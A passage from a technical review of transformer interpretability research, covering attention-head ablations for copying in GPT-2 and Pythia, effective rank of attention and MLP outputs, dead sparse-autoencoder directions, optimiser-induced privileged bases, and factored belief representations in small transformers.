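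| Heads ablated in GPT-2 small | Number of heads | Copying gain removed | Median for random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The other 24 community heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Community without the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

Ablating the whole community raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, so the damage was moderate but not confined to copying. The community also contains more of the copying mechanism than the five induction heads. Removing only head 4.11 had almost no effect and removing the other 24 heads had little effect, but removing all 25 eliminated 72.9% of the gain. Some of the 24 can apparently substitute for head 4.11 when it is missing.

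*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) had reported similar redundancy in a two-layer model trained to match images with labels given earlier in the input. Ablating the strongest induction head reduced accuracy by only about 1 percentage point. Keeping that head and ablating the other seven in its layer still left accuracy at about 98%. Three previous-token heads provided input to the induction heads, with no fixed one-to-one pairing.

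The result held up well in GPT-2 medium, where the community removed 93.4% of the gain and random groups 2.0%. The five strongest induction heads removed only 4.7% there. Evidence from the other models is less clear:

- In Pythia-160m, the community removed 86.2%, but random groups with the same number of heads in each layer removed 27.4%.
- In GPT-2 large, random groups removed 20 to 24%, and ablating the community raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats.
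- In Pythia-2.8B, the community includes 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. It removed 97.1%, against 2.9% for random groups of the same size drawn from the remaining heads, but a group this large says little about which heads matter.
- In GPT-Neo, random groups removed 64 to 97%, so the test is uninformative.

Wang did not ablate the other four communities in GPT-2 small, so we don't know whether they also correspond to particular abilities. The map does identify some neurons that contribute to copying. Ablating the 1,000 neurons whose outputs align best with the inputs of the five induction heads removed 19.5% of GPT-2 small's copying gain, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. Ablating only the top 100 removed less than 1%, so the contribution to copying is spread over many neurons.

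### Deleting a two-dimensional plane

The map can also rank directions in the stream by how many heads use them. For a direction v of length 1, Wang adds up C² between v and every head's query, key, value and output matrix, along with the matrices that connect the stream to tokens and positions. Each matrix has equal influence on the total, whatever its size. If G_X is XXᵀ for each matrix X, the total is

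vᵀSv, where S = Σ_X G_X / tr(G_X)

and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The eigenvectors of S with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that the heads share most.

Wang chose the two of the top ten whose overlap with position information was largest relative to their overlap with the token embeddings, reasoning that copying requires a model to keep track of positions. GPT-2's weights include a matrix of position vectors, but Pythia has no such matrix, so Wang averaged its stream at each position over sequences of random tokens. The choice of plane in the Pythia models therefore depends on activations as well as weights.

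Wang then subtracted the stream's projection onto this plane before every layer and before the unembedding. This removed 82 to 96% of the copying gain in six models, while random planes removed at most 3%. The six exclude GPT-Neo, because random planes removed 60 to 98% of its gain. The table also gives results for the plane in which the middle layer's activations vary most, found by principal component analysis. Losses are measured on ordinary text, in nats.

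| Model | Chosen plane: copying removed | Chosen plane: rise in loss | Principal components: copying removed | Principal components: rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 | 87.4% | 7.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 | 88.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 | 86.6% | 3.4 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 8.1 | 42.0% | 3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 | 78.0% | 7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 | 84.5% | 8.2 |

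Wang concludes that the plane carries the model's ability to copy. But deleting the plane also raises ordinary loss, which makes it hard to accept that the plane's role is specific to copying. Even a rise of 1.3 nats divides the probability of the correct token by 3.7, on a geometric average, and a rise of 8.1 nats divides it by about 3,300. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so the Pythia models can barely predict text after the deletion, and it is not surprising that they also stop copying.

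To support the claim, Wang shows that in GPT-2 small the loss on the second block rose from 0.25 to 11.89 nats, while the loss on the first block barely changed, from 12.56 to 12.84. The rise on the second block does show that copying stopped. But the first block consists of random tokens, which even an intact model can't predict, so the stable loss doesn't show that the model's other abilities survived.

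In the GPT-2 models, comparisons with other planes give some evidence that deleting the chosen plane affects copying selectively. In GPT-2 small, deleting it removed more copying than deleting the principal components did, and did less than a quarter of the damage to ordinary prediction. Ablating the 30-head community was even more selective. The Pythia results are mixed. In Pythia-6.9B, deleting the two coordinates with the largest activations raised the loss by 8.4 nats but removed only 36.5% of the copying gain, so general damage doesn't always stop copying to the same extent. In Pythia-2.8B, however, deleting the two main directions of the position matrix removed slightly more copying than deleting the chosen plane (87.9%) and raised the loss by less (6.5 nats).

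The deletion method may cause some of the damage. When ablating heads, Wang fixed their values at the average instead of zero, because later layers rely on a component's constant output and removing it makes the component look more important than it is. Subtracting the projection, however, sets both coordinates of the plane to zero, which also removes any constant part. Fixing the coordinates at their average would show how much of the effect comes from information that varies with the text. Until someone does this, the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that copying, along with much else the model does, depends on these two directions.

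### Possible connections and actual use

The scores in the map describe only what the weights permit. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the weights of three models with their activity. For every pair of heads, they added up the norms of the matrix products for key, query and value composition. They also ran the models on ordinary text and measured how closely the lengths of the two heads' outputs rose and fell together, after correcting for the length of the residual stream. Across all pairs, the correlation between the two measures was −0.03 in GPT-2 small, 0.00 in Pythia-160m and 0.075 in Llama-3.1-8B.

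The correlation also differs by depth, which the overall figures don't show. In Pythia-160m, it was 0.40 in the first third of the layers and −0.07 in the last third. In GPT-2 small, it was 0.20 in both the middle and the last third. So the weights predict some joint activity, but how much depends on the model and the layer.

The connections may be in use even though the correlation is near zero. Li and colleagues did not divide their scores by the sizes of the matrices, so a head with large weights gets high scores whatever its direction. The length of an output also doesn't indicate its direction. A position signal like the one in GPT-2's inhibition channel can change sign while its length stays the same. Conversely, two heads may be active together because they respond to the same input, even if neither reads the other's output.

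Activity does contain information about circuits. Li and colleagues grouped GPT-2 small's heads by joint activity alone and partly recovered the heads' roles in the IOI circuit. On a scale from 0 to 1, the groups' match with the known roles scored 0.37 to 0.41, compared with 0.05 for groups from a model with random weights.

For single neurons, weights and activity agree more closely. Wang found that neuron pairs with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5 had a median absolute correlation of 0.31 on ordinary text, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. We would still have to intervene on the first neuron to show that its output drives the second.

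## How much of the stream attention and MLP layers write to

A model's weights show which parts of the stream a layer can write to, but researchers have to record the layer's outputs to find out which parts it writes to on real text. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. They collected 10 million each of attention outputs, MLP outputs and stream vectors from the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, whose stream has 4,096 dimensions. The attention outputs varied in far fewer dimensions than the MLP outputs or the stream vectors.

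### Effective rank

Recorded activations vary at least slightly in every direction, so their ordinary rank is nearly always the full width of the stream. Effective rank gives weak directions less weight. Subtract the average vector, stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix, and compute its singular values σₖ. If pₖ is σₖ divided by the sum of all the singular values, then

effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ).

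If d singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is d. The singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 make up 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of their sum, which gives an effective rank of 3.4 out of 4, or 84%.

Effective rank can mislead in two ways. It can be high even when one direction holds most of the variance, because variance is proportional to the squared singular values. In this example, the strongest direction holds 16/22 of the variance, or 73%. A single large singular value can also lower the effective rank. If one of 4,096 singular values makes up a tenth of the sum and the others are equal, the effective rank is about 2,470, or 60% of the width.

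### Three measurements

The effective rank was about 60% of the width for attention outputs and about 90% for MLP outputs and the stream. For attention outputs, 74.7% of the singular values were more than 1% of the largest. In the example with one huge value, all the others are only about 0.2% of it, so one huge direction can't explain the 60% figure. For MLP outputs and the stream, every singular value was more than 1% of the largest.

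Wang and colleagues also measured how many directions the model needs. They set one layer's attention output to zero, restored it along its strongest singular directions, and checked how much of the lost performance came back. Restoring 39.1% of the dimensions, or about 1,600, recovered over 99% of the lost performance. For the same recovery, MLP outputs needed 95.3% of their dimensions and the stream needed 96.9%. The test was stricter for attention outputs than for the stream, because deleting one attention output does much less damage than deleting the whole stream, so the remaining 1% is a smaller error.

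The middle layers of other models gave these effective ranks, as a share of the width:

| Model and text | Attention outputs | MLP outputs | Stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, mixed English | 67% | 92% | 85% |
| Pythia-160m, mixed English | 57% | 77% | 86% |
| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English | 65% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 58% | 87% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, code | 59% | 85% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English | 44% | 58% | 39% |

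Attention outputs have a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in every row. The stream is not always close to full rank, and in two of the three Qwen rows its effective rank is lower than that of the attention outputs. A few very large singular values could be the reason.

### Why attention outputs are narrower

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads with 128 dimensions each, which together could just fill the stream. Let z be the outputs of all heads placed end to end, before the output matrix W_O maps them to the stream. For a direction e of length 1 in the stream, let v = W_Oᵀe. The variance of the attention output along e is then

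‖v‖² × (variance of z along v/‖v‖).

A direction in the attention output can be weak because the heads' results vary little or because the output matrix shrinks them. Wang and colleagues found that the output matrix confines the output to considerably fewer directions than the heads' own activity does. They suggest that the heads' write subspaces overlap, which fits the many aligned pairs in the census of weights.

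Partial overlap also lowers the effective rank. Suppose two heads write independent signals of variance 1 along directions with a cosine of 0.9. Their combined variance is 1.9 along the direction midway between them and 0.1 at right angles to it, so the effective rank is 1.6 instead of 2.

Some overlap also arises by chance. If z varied equally in all directions and W_O were a square matrix of independent random numbers, the effective rank would be about 80% of the width. Only the drop from 80% to 60% therefore needs to be explained by training. The MLP layer's output matrix has 14,336 inputs for the same 4,096 outputs, and a random matrix of that shape would give an effective rank of about 96% of the width. The difference in matrix shape alone could account for about half of the gap in effective rank between attention and MLP outputs.

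### Separation has to be finer than a layer

These figures mean that the layers write to overlapping parts of the stream, so each layer can't have its own block. Two subspaces with a and b dimensions must share at least a + b − d dimensions of a d-dimensional stream. The attention output needs 1,600 dimensions and the MLP output needs 3,900, so they must share at least 1,400. If other MLP layers are similar, any two of them share over 90% of the stream's dimensions.

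Smaller units, such as single heads, singular directions or features, can still be separate from one another, as the one- and two-dimensional channels in GPT-2 small are. Layers may also use different directions on different tokens. The measurements pool millions of tokens, so an MLP layer that writes to a few directions on each token can still cover nearly the whole stream in total.

In a small model trained on a single task, even whole layers can use separate subspaces. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained one-layer transformers with a 128-dimensional stream to add numbers modulo 97. Such models often grok, meaning they memorise the training examples first and learn to solve new ones only much later. For each component, the researchers took the subspace spanned by the 11 directions that it read or wrote most strongly. They compared pairs of these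 subspaces by their principal angles, which are found by matching each direction in one subspace with the closest available direction in the other. The average cosine of these angles is 1 for identical subspaces.

| Subspaces compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Attention writes, MLP reads | 0.923 |
| MLP writes, unembedding reads | 0.885 |
| MLP reads, MLP writes | 0.330 |
| MLP reads, main number directions in the embedding | 0.252 |
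| Random subspaces | 0.248 |

Each component therefore reads from almost exactly the subspace that the previous one writes to, but the MLP layer's input and output subspaces overlap little more than random ones. The MLP layer also reads very little directly from the embedding's number directions, so the computation passes through three nearly unrelated parts of the stream. Three 11-dimensional subspaces fit easily into 128 dimensions, whereas Llama's layers have to share limited space.

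A close match between what attention writes and what the MLP layer reads doesn't show that a model has learned the general method. The cosine between the two was just as high in runs that memorised the examples but never grokked, averaging 0.839 to 0.947 depending on the training settings.

### Dictionary directions that are never used

The narrowness of attention outputs leaves many dictionary directions unused in sparse autoencoders trained on them. Wang and colleagues call a direction "dead" if it never activates in 10 million tokens. They trained autoencoders on three layers of Llama-3.1-8B with 32,768 directions, of which 64 could be active at once. On attention outputs, 55 to 76% of the directions were dead. On the residual stream, the share was 8% in layer 15 and below 0.1% in layers 7 and 23.

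Effective rank does not fully explain how many directions are dead. When only 32 directions could be active, 46% were dead on the stream in layer 15 and 0.3% in layer 23, although the stream had almost the same effective rank in both layers.

The researchers don't settle why some of the autoencoder's directions are never active, but the cause may be geometric. Directions are normally random at the start of training. If most of the variation lies in a 768-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional stream, a random direction has only about 19% of its squared length in that subspace. Directions that are active early in training can turn towards the subspace and respond up to 2.3 times as strongly. Those still pointing at random may then never rank among the few allowed to be active, and the reconstruction error doesn't correct directions that are never active.

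Projecting all starting directions onto the strongest singular directions of the data, here the top 768, remedies this. With 32,768 directions and 50 active at once, it cut the average number of dead directions from 16,144 to 4. An established method that adds a training penalty to revive dead directions left 55. Starting in a random subspace of the same size made the results worse, so the improvement depends on choosing the active subspace, not just a smaller one.

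With a million directions, the new starting point alone still left many dead, more than the penalty did. This is partly because of Adam, the usual optimiser, which keeps running averages of each parameter's past gradients. If a direction is inactive for a long time, its averages become outdated, and when it activates they can cause an oversized update that makes it inactive again. A variant called SparseAdam updates a direction and its averages only when the direction is active. Combining SparseAdam with the new starting point reduced the share of dead directions from 87% to below 1%.

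The larger working dictionary improved accuracy modestly, reducing reconstruction error by 5% in the 32,768-direction test. The directions were no easier to interpret. In a blind rating, 31 of 50 directions from the new method showed a clear pattern with at most two exceptions, compared with 30 of 50 from the standard method. The new method also gives little benefit on a stream that is already close to full rank.

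### Why variance is a poor guide to importance

A direction with little variance can still matter. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and found that the unembedding direction of the predicted token was nearly orthogonal to the main axes of variation. Disturbing the rest of the stream, which spans thousands of low-variance dimensions, also changed the models' output. This is a reason not to discard all of those dimensions as noise, but it doesn't show that any particular one is important.

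A few coordinates of the residual stream have enormous values that carry little information about the text. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values. This is surprising because rotating the stream leaves the model's function unchanged, so one would expect a strong feature to spread over many coordinates. The paper also reports kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more common. The coordinates' kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

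The architecture did not cause the extreme values, which persisted when Elhage and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike. When they then trained a model with a fixed rotation between the stream and the layers, the extreme values disappeared from the stream's own coordinates and appeared in the rotated coordinates in which the layers computed. This model performed as well as one without the rotation, so rounding errors were an unlikely cause and Adam remained the most likely one.

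Adam scales each parameter's update by the size of that parameter's past gradients, so its path depends on the choice of coordinates, unlike that of plain gradient descent. With a gradient of (3, 1), Adam's first step changes both parameters by about the same amount. If we rotate the coordinates so that the same gradient lies along one axis, the step follows the gradient exactly. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces this to the squaring of individual gradient entries, which gives a different result after a rotation.

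To test this, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with gradient descent in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. The kurtosis ended more than 100 above the normal value with Adam but stayed at about the normal value throughout with gradient descent, which took roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence, but only about one small model. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) cites similar evidence from a larger one, a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens with a different optimiser and that didn't have the usual extreme values.

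The largest values in the residual stream can be hundreds or thousands of times the typical one. They occur mostly at a single token, often the first, and hardly change from text to text. McClendon and colleagues found that three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in random seed had no overlap in their three largest coordinates, so chance in training determines which coordinates these are. The size of the largest values depends on weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights. Quadrupling weight decay roughly halves the peak value.

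Such coordinates can dominate a variance analysis. If a coordinate is 1,000 at the first of 1,024 tokens and has an ordinary variance of 1 across the others, its overall variance is nearly 1,000. The first principal component would then mainly separate the first token from the rest. To limit this problem, Wang, Ge and colleagues left out vectors whose length was more than five standard deviations from the average.

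Depth distorts comparisons too, because the stream usually gets longer from layer to layer. If a layer adds Δ to the stream h, then

‖h + Δ‖² = ‖h‖² + 2h·Δ + ‖Δ‖².

Orthogonal updates of equal length make the stream's length grow with the square root of the number of layers. If equal-length updates instead point the same way as the stream, its length grows in proportion to the number of layers. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes approximately this linear growth early in training. Growth is faster if later layers also write larger updates. In GPT-2 XL, the length increases by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which multiplies it by nearly 5 and the squared length by about 24. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists designs that limit the growth, for example by shrinking each layer's normalised input or normalising its output again.

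If researchers pool raw activations from many layers, the late layers' longer vectors will dominate the principal components, even if the early layers carry just as much information. Rescaling each layer's vectors to the same average length avoids this. Within one late layer, however, a direction may rank high mainly because a recent layer wrote to it, while an older signal may rank low even though later layers still use it.

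## Small transformers trained on data with known parts

The studies so far found that components separate their signals to some degree, but they do not explain why training would produce this separation. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) propose that it saves dimensions. If the data come from several processes running side by side, a model can track each one in its own small subspace, which takes far fewer dimensions than tracking every combination. They tested this on artificial data, for which they could calculate in advance how many dimensions each approach needs.

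### Beliefs over hidden states

Most of their data come from hidden Markov models. Such a process is always in one of a few hidden states. At each step it may change state, and it then emits a token that depends on the state it is now in. One of these processes, Mess3, has three states, each with its own token. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the resulting state's token with probability 0.6 and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.2.

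An observer who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the state but can calculate the probability of each state. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief. Before any token appears, the belief is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). After the first state's token, it is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). If the same token appears again, the first probability rises to 0.73. If the second state's token appears instead, the belief becomes about (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). An ideal predictor needs only the belief, because it contains all the information past tokens give about future ones.

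Three probabilities that sum to 1 have only two degrees of freedom, so all possible beliefs form a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. The beliefs that actual token sequences produce form a fractal pattern inside it. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), an earlier paper by Shai and others, reports that a linear projection of a trained transformer's final residual stream reproduces this pattern.

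*Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) found that the match improved smoothly with training in 16 small models. But in one model trained for much longer, the error eventually rose slightly and began to level off. A finite transformer can't represent these beliefs exactly, so training may settle on an approximation.

### Five processes behind one token

Shai and colleagues ran five processes in parallel, three copies of Mess3 and two of a process called Bloch Walk. Bloch Walk has four possible outputs and no finite set of hidden states, but two numbers are enough to summarise its past, so its equivalent of a belief also takes two dimensions.

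At each step, the five outputs together determine a single token. Each of the 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations has its own arbitrary number, and the model receives only this number. Nothing in the data indicates, for example, that two particular tokens differ only in the output of the first process.

A model could represent the hidden states in two ways. A joint representation holds a probability for every combination of states. With three dimensions per process, it has 3⁵ = 243 entries, which vary in 242 dimensions because they are normalised. A factored representation holds the five beliefs separately, each in its own plane, with the planes orthogonal to each other. This takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. For ten three-state processes, the joint representation would take 59,048 dimensions and the factored one 20.

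The factored representation loses nothing if the processes are conditionally independent, meaning that once the token is known, each process's state updates separately from the others. For two processes, let p(s) and q(t) be the current beliefs. Let Mₓ(s→s′) be the probability that the first process moves from s to s′ and produces its part of token x, and let Nₓ(t→t′) be the same for the second. After token x, the joint probability of s′ and t′ is proportional to

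Σₛ Σₜ p(s) q(t) Mₓ(s→s′) Nₓ(t→t′) = [Σₛ p(s) Mₓ(s→s′)] × [Σₜ q(t) Nₓ(t→t′)].

A joint belief that starts as a product of separate beliefs therefore remains exactly equal to their product. The processes can still influence one another through their outputs. In one experiment, they formed a chain in which the outputs of earlier processes changed how later ones behaved. The condition still held, and the trained model again used about 10 dimensions.

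### A worked case with two processes

Shai and colleagues illustrate the difference with two simple processes. Each has two states, which we can call left and right. In the left state, a process always emits 1, then moves right half the time and otherwise stays. In the right state, half the time it emits 0 and moves left, and otherwise it emits 1 and stays. We therefore know that a process is in the left state right after it emits 0.

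If a and b are the probabilities that the first and second processes are in the left state, the joint belief over left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right is

(ab, a(1 − b), (1 − a)b, (1 − a)(1 − b)).

The probabilities a and b both start at 1/2. If both processes emit 1, a and b fall to 1/3, and the joint belief is (1/9, 2/9, 2/9, 4/9). If the first emits 0 and the second emits 1, a rises to 1, b falls to 1/3, and the joint belief is (1/3, 2/3, 0, 0).

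Four probabilities that sum to 1 fill a three-dimensional tetrahedron. The joint beliefs here lie on a curved surface inside it. This surface reaches all four corners, so no plane can contain it. The joint representation therefore needs three dimensions, even though a and b determine every point. The factored representation needs only two, one for a and one for b. It is a linear function of the joint belief, since a is the sum of the first two probabilities and b is the sum of the first and third.

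Noise breaks this equivalence. Suppose a faulty channel replaces a fifth of the tokens with random ones, and the first token received shows 0 from both processes. A genuine pair of zeros has probability 0.8 × 1/16 = 0.05, and a random pair has probability 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.05, so the two explanations are equally likely. If the token is genuine, both processes are in the left state. If it is random, all four combinations of states remain equally likely. The joint belief is therefore (5/8, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8), and a and b are both 3/4.

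Multiplying these separate beliefs gives (9/16, 3/16, 3/16, 1/16), which is wrong because the factored representation can't express how the two processes' states depend on each other. If one process is in the right state, the token must have been noise, so the probability that the other is in the left state is only 1/2.

### What training produced

The main experiments used transformers with four layers, a 120-dimensional residual stream and sequences of eight tokens. After training, linear regression on the final residual stream recovered all five beliefs accurately. This result is consistent with either kind of representation, because the separate beliefs are linear functions of the joint belief.

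The number of dimensions in use distinguishes a factored representation from a joint one. To explain 95% of the stream's variance, the factored representation would need 10 dimensions and the joint representation 135. Before training, the stream needed about 100. This number soon fell below 10, then rose to 11 and levelled off. Most of the variation therefore matches the factored prediction, though the remaining 5% of the variance could still contain some joint information.

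A 120-dimensional stream could not have held 135 dimensions, so the wider models are a stronger test. They had 480 dimensions, enough for the full joint representation, but also ended up close to the factored one. Sequences of 33 and 101 tokens gave similar results.

To test whether the planes were orthogonal, Shai and colleagues held the outputs of four processes fixed and varied the fifth. They subtracted the average activation for each fixed setting and applied principal component analysis to what remained. The five processes needed a total of 14 dimensions when counted separately but only 12 when pooled, so their subspaces partly overlapped.

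This comparison detects shared directions but gives little information about angles, because two lines only 10° apart still span two dimensions. The average squared cosine of the principal angles between two planes measures their overlap more directly. For the planes spanned by each process's two main directions, this overlap fell markedly during training in all ten pairs of processes. It did not fall in the same way when weaker directions were included.

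Random planes in a 120-dimensional stream also overlap little, by 2/120 or less than 2% on average. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) raises this issue for a 128-dimensional model and compares the model's subspaces with 2,000 random ones. One subspace that emerged in training, and that the model needed for its predictions, was no more orthogonal to another than random subspaces would be. Shai and colleagues instead compared their planes with those in untrained models, which overlapped substantially. This shows that training removes the overlap, but not that it makes the planes more orthogonal than random ones.

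The separation is already present in the token embedding, before any layer runs. The trained embedding matrix had about 12 singular values of meaningful size, as expected if each token's vector were a sum of five parts, one for each process's output. Three of the processes have three possible outputs, which form a triangle and take two dimensions. The other two have four, which form a tetrahedron and take three dimensions, so the total is 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. Individual directions in the embedding also grouped tokens by the output of particular processes. None of this structure existed before training, so the model must have learned from the sequences alone which tokens shared an output.

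### Learning the cheaper form first

Shai and colleagues then added noise by replacing between 0.1% and 50% of tokens at random. With this noise, as in the two-process example, a factored representation predicts less well than a joint one. But at every noise level, the models first compressed to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps and expanded only later. With up to 5% noise, they stayed close to the noise-free result. At 10% and above, they used more dimensions as the noise increased. Even at 50%, the distribution of variance ended up closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

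Shai and colleagues interpret this as an inductive bias, a tendency of training to reach some solutions more readily than others. The experiment clearly shows which form comes first, but the reason is less certain. Tracking each process separately may improve accuracy the most early in training, while the correlations between processes may add smaller improvements and take longer to learn. Training would then follow the same order even if extra dimensions carried no penalty.

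Recurrent neural networks show the same tendency, although they have no residual stream and instead read one token at a time, repeatedly updating a single vector. A simple recurrent network with a width of 32 also needed about 10 dimensions to explain 95% of the variance, while one with a width of 64 needed about 16. LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with learned gates that control what they retain, spread over more dimensions even at a width of 32. A recurrent network with a width of 256 had room for the joint representation but still came closer to the factored one. The structure of the data therefore seems to favour factoring in several architectures, though transformers show it most sharply. Shai and colleagues leave open why the architectures differ.

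Besides saving dimensions, factoring may help a model handle new combinations of concepts. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that a model needs orthogonal directions for different concepts to do this. In pretrained image models, directions for different concepts had an average similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained model.

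### Why directions within a plane overlap

Although the planes for different processes become nearly orthogonal, the directions within each plane do not. Measured from the centre of the Mess3 triangle, the three corners point 120° apart, so any two have a cosine of −0.5. This angle reflects the fact that evidence for one state is also evidence against the others. Distances in the triangle are meaningful too, since contexts that lead to similar predictions have nearby points.

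Shai and colleagues use this to challenge an assumption behind sparse autoencoders. In the usual account of superposition, features overlap because the model has too few dimensions, and should become orthogonal if it has enough. But even the 480-dimensional models used only about two dimensions per process. More width would not remove this kind of overlap, because the overlap represents how the states are related. A belief also always has some value, so its plane is in use at almost every token. They suggest that this may help explain why some autoencoder directions are active much of the time, although sparse autoencoders are designed on the assumption that features are usually absent.

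They conclude that their results invalidate the assumption. This is true if every hidden state counts as a separate feature, but if the whole plane is the feature, the assumption largely holds, because the planes became nearly orthogonal. In practice, an autoencoder may split one belief into several directions that look like unrelated features, though the information need not be lost. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) recovered all five parts of a similar toy dataset by grouping such directions.

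### Tests in pretrained language models

These experiments are much simpler than language, with only five processes, ample room in the stream, and tokens that carry information about every process at once. Text has many more hidden variables, which often influence one another. Shai and colleagues argue that large models should be under even more pressure to factor, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. This is plausible, but factoring only reduces the number of dimensions needed per variable, and the stream may still lack room to give every variable its own orthogonal subspace.

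*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) tested whether models form such beliefs from realistic text. Jerpelea had a language model write ordinary text while steering it along one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one changed at random, but only to a neighbour. A 110-million-parameter model trained on this text represented the belief about the active direction fairly well, with a linear reading that explained 49% of the belief's variation. A control model reached 41% after training on text in which the active direction could jump to any other, so most of this accuracy did not depend on learning the ring. The study planted only one variable, so it could not test whether separate variables occupy separate subspaces.

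Levinson looked for similar structures in Gemma-2-9B, where nobody knows the hidden variables. In five of 13 groups of autoencoder features that seemed to form triangles or tetrahedra, the features' combined position predicted the next token better than any single feature did. This was not true of any of the three random groups. Steering the model supported only one of the five, and its steering score of 0.42 was not far above the best random group's 0.36. These results make belief-like geometry in Gemma plausible but not established.

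Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) tested factoring itself in *The Shape of Beliefs* and got a negative result. They gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model's predictions came to match the distribution, and its residual stream varied along curved paths as the mean or the spread changed. If the mean and the spread had independent subspaces, adding the shift for a new mean to the shift for a new spread should predict the stream when both change. These sums did not match the measured positions. However, the uncertainty about the mean depends on the spread, so the two are not conditionally independent, and the theory does not require them to factor exactly.

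The separation between subspaces may also vary with depth. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama calculates with cyclic concepts, found that the subspaces for the two inputs overlapped well above chance just before the layer that combined them. A model that combines two variables may therefore represent them in separate subspaces first and in overlapping ones later.

*Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (Zhang and Marin-Llobet, 2026) is the closest counterpart to Shai and colleagues' experiment. Zhang and Marin-Llobet wrote documents that switched between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four, which created two independent timers, each counting the sentences since the last switch. For each timer, in ten models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters, they found the plane in the middle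 layer's residual stream that contained the average activations for three values of that timer. They then removed one plane at a time and trained a new linear reader on what remained. Random guessing would be 33.3% accurate.

| Timer | Nothing removed | Own plane removed | Other timer's plane removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 89.7% | 42.6% | 88.8% |
| Topic | 48.6% | 39.9% | 48.1% |

Each timer could therefore be read almost as well without the other's plane. The two timers' effects on the stream were also mostly additive. Interactions accounted for only about 10% of the variation among the average activations for the nine timer combinations, compared with 5% expected from sampling error alone.

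But the planes were not orthogonal. The smallest angle between them averaged 54°, compared with 80° for unrelated planes. Each plane also contained some information about the other timer. Removing one plane did little harm to the other timer because a new reader could use directions outside the overlap. Much of the overlap came from a single shared direction, and without it the remaining directions were 78° apart. Tests with other kinds of event suggest that the timers partly share a general signal for how recently something changed. In the toy results, by contrast, the planes became nearly orthogonal.

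Zhang and Marin-Llobet also shifted the stream from one timer value's average towards another's. A full shift changed a linear reader's output in 94% of cases. They then tested how one of these shifts, from one to two sentences since the last language switch, affected the models' predictions of the next sentence. Its effect was larger than that of an equally large shift of the topic timer in five models and smaller in the other five. The models' predictions did depend on the language schedule, so the models must have represented it in some form, but this experiment does not show that they used the language timer's plane.

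## Finding subspaces without labels

Shai and colleagues generated their own data, so they knew which processes to look for in the residual stream. Nobody has a list of what to look for in a language model trained on ordinary text. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn divide the whole stream into orthogonal subspaces using only recorded activations. Many of the subspaces they find have a recognisable function, such as holding the previous token.

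### Features that exclude one another

The method assumes that mutually exclusive features can have overlapping directions, while features that often occur together tend to be orthogonal. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "cat", so its possible identities form a group in which only one feature is active at a time. The directions in this group can overlap with little interference. But a certain previous token and a certain topic may often occur together, and overlap would then distort the readings of both features.

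If a model follows this pattern, each group of features has its own subspace, at right angles to the others, and the features within a group are in superposition. Huang and Hahn compare such a subspace to a variable in a program, which can take many values but only one at a time. They argue that exclusivity may matter more for superposition than rarity does, because two rare features can still occur together if they are related.

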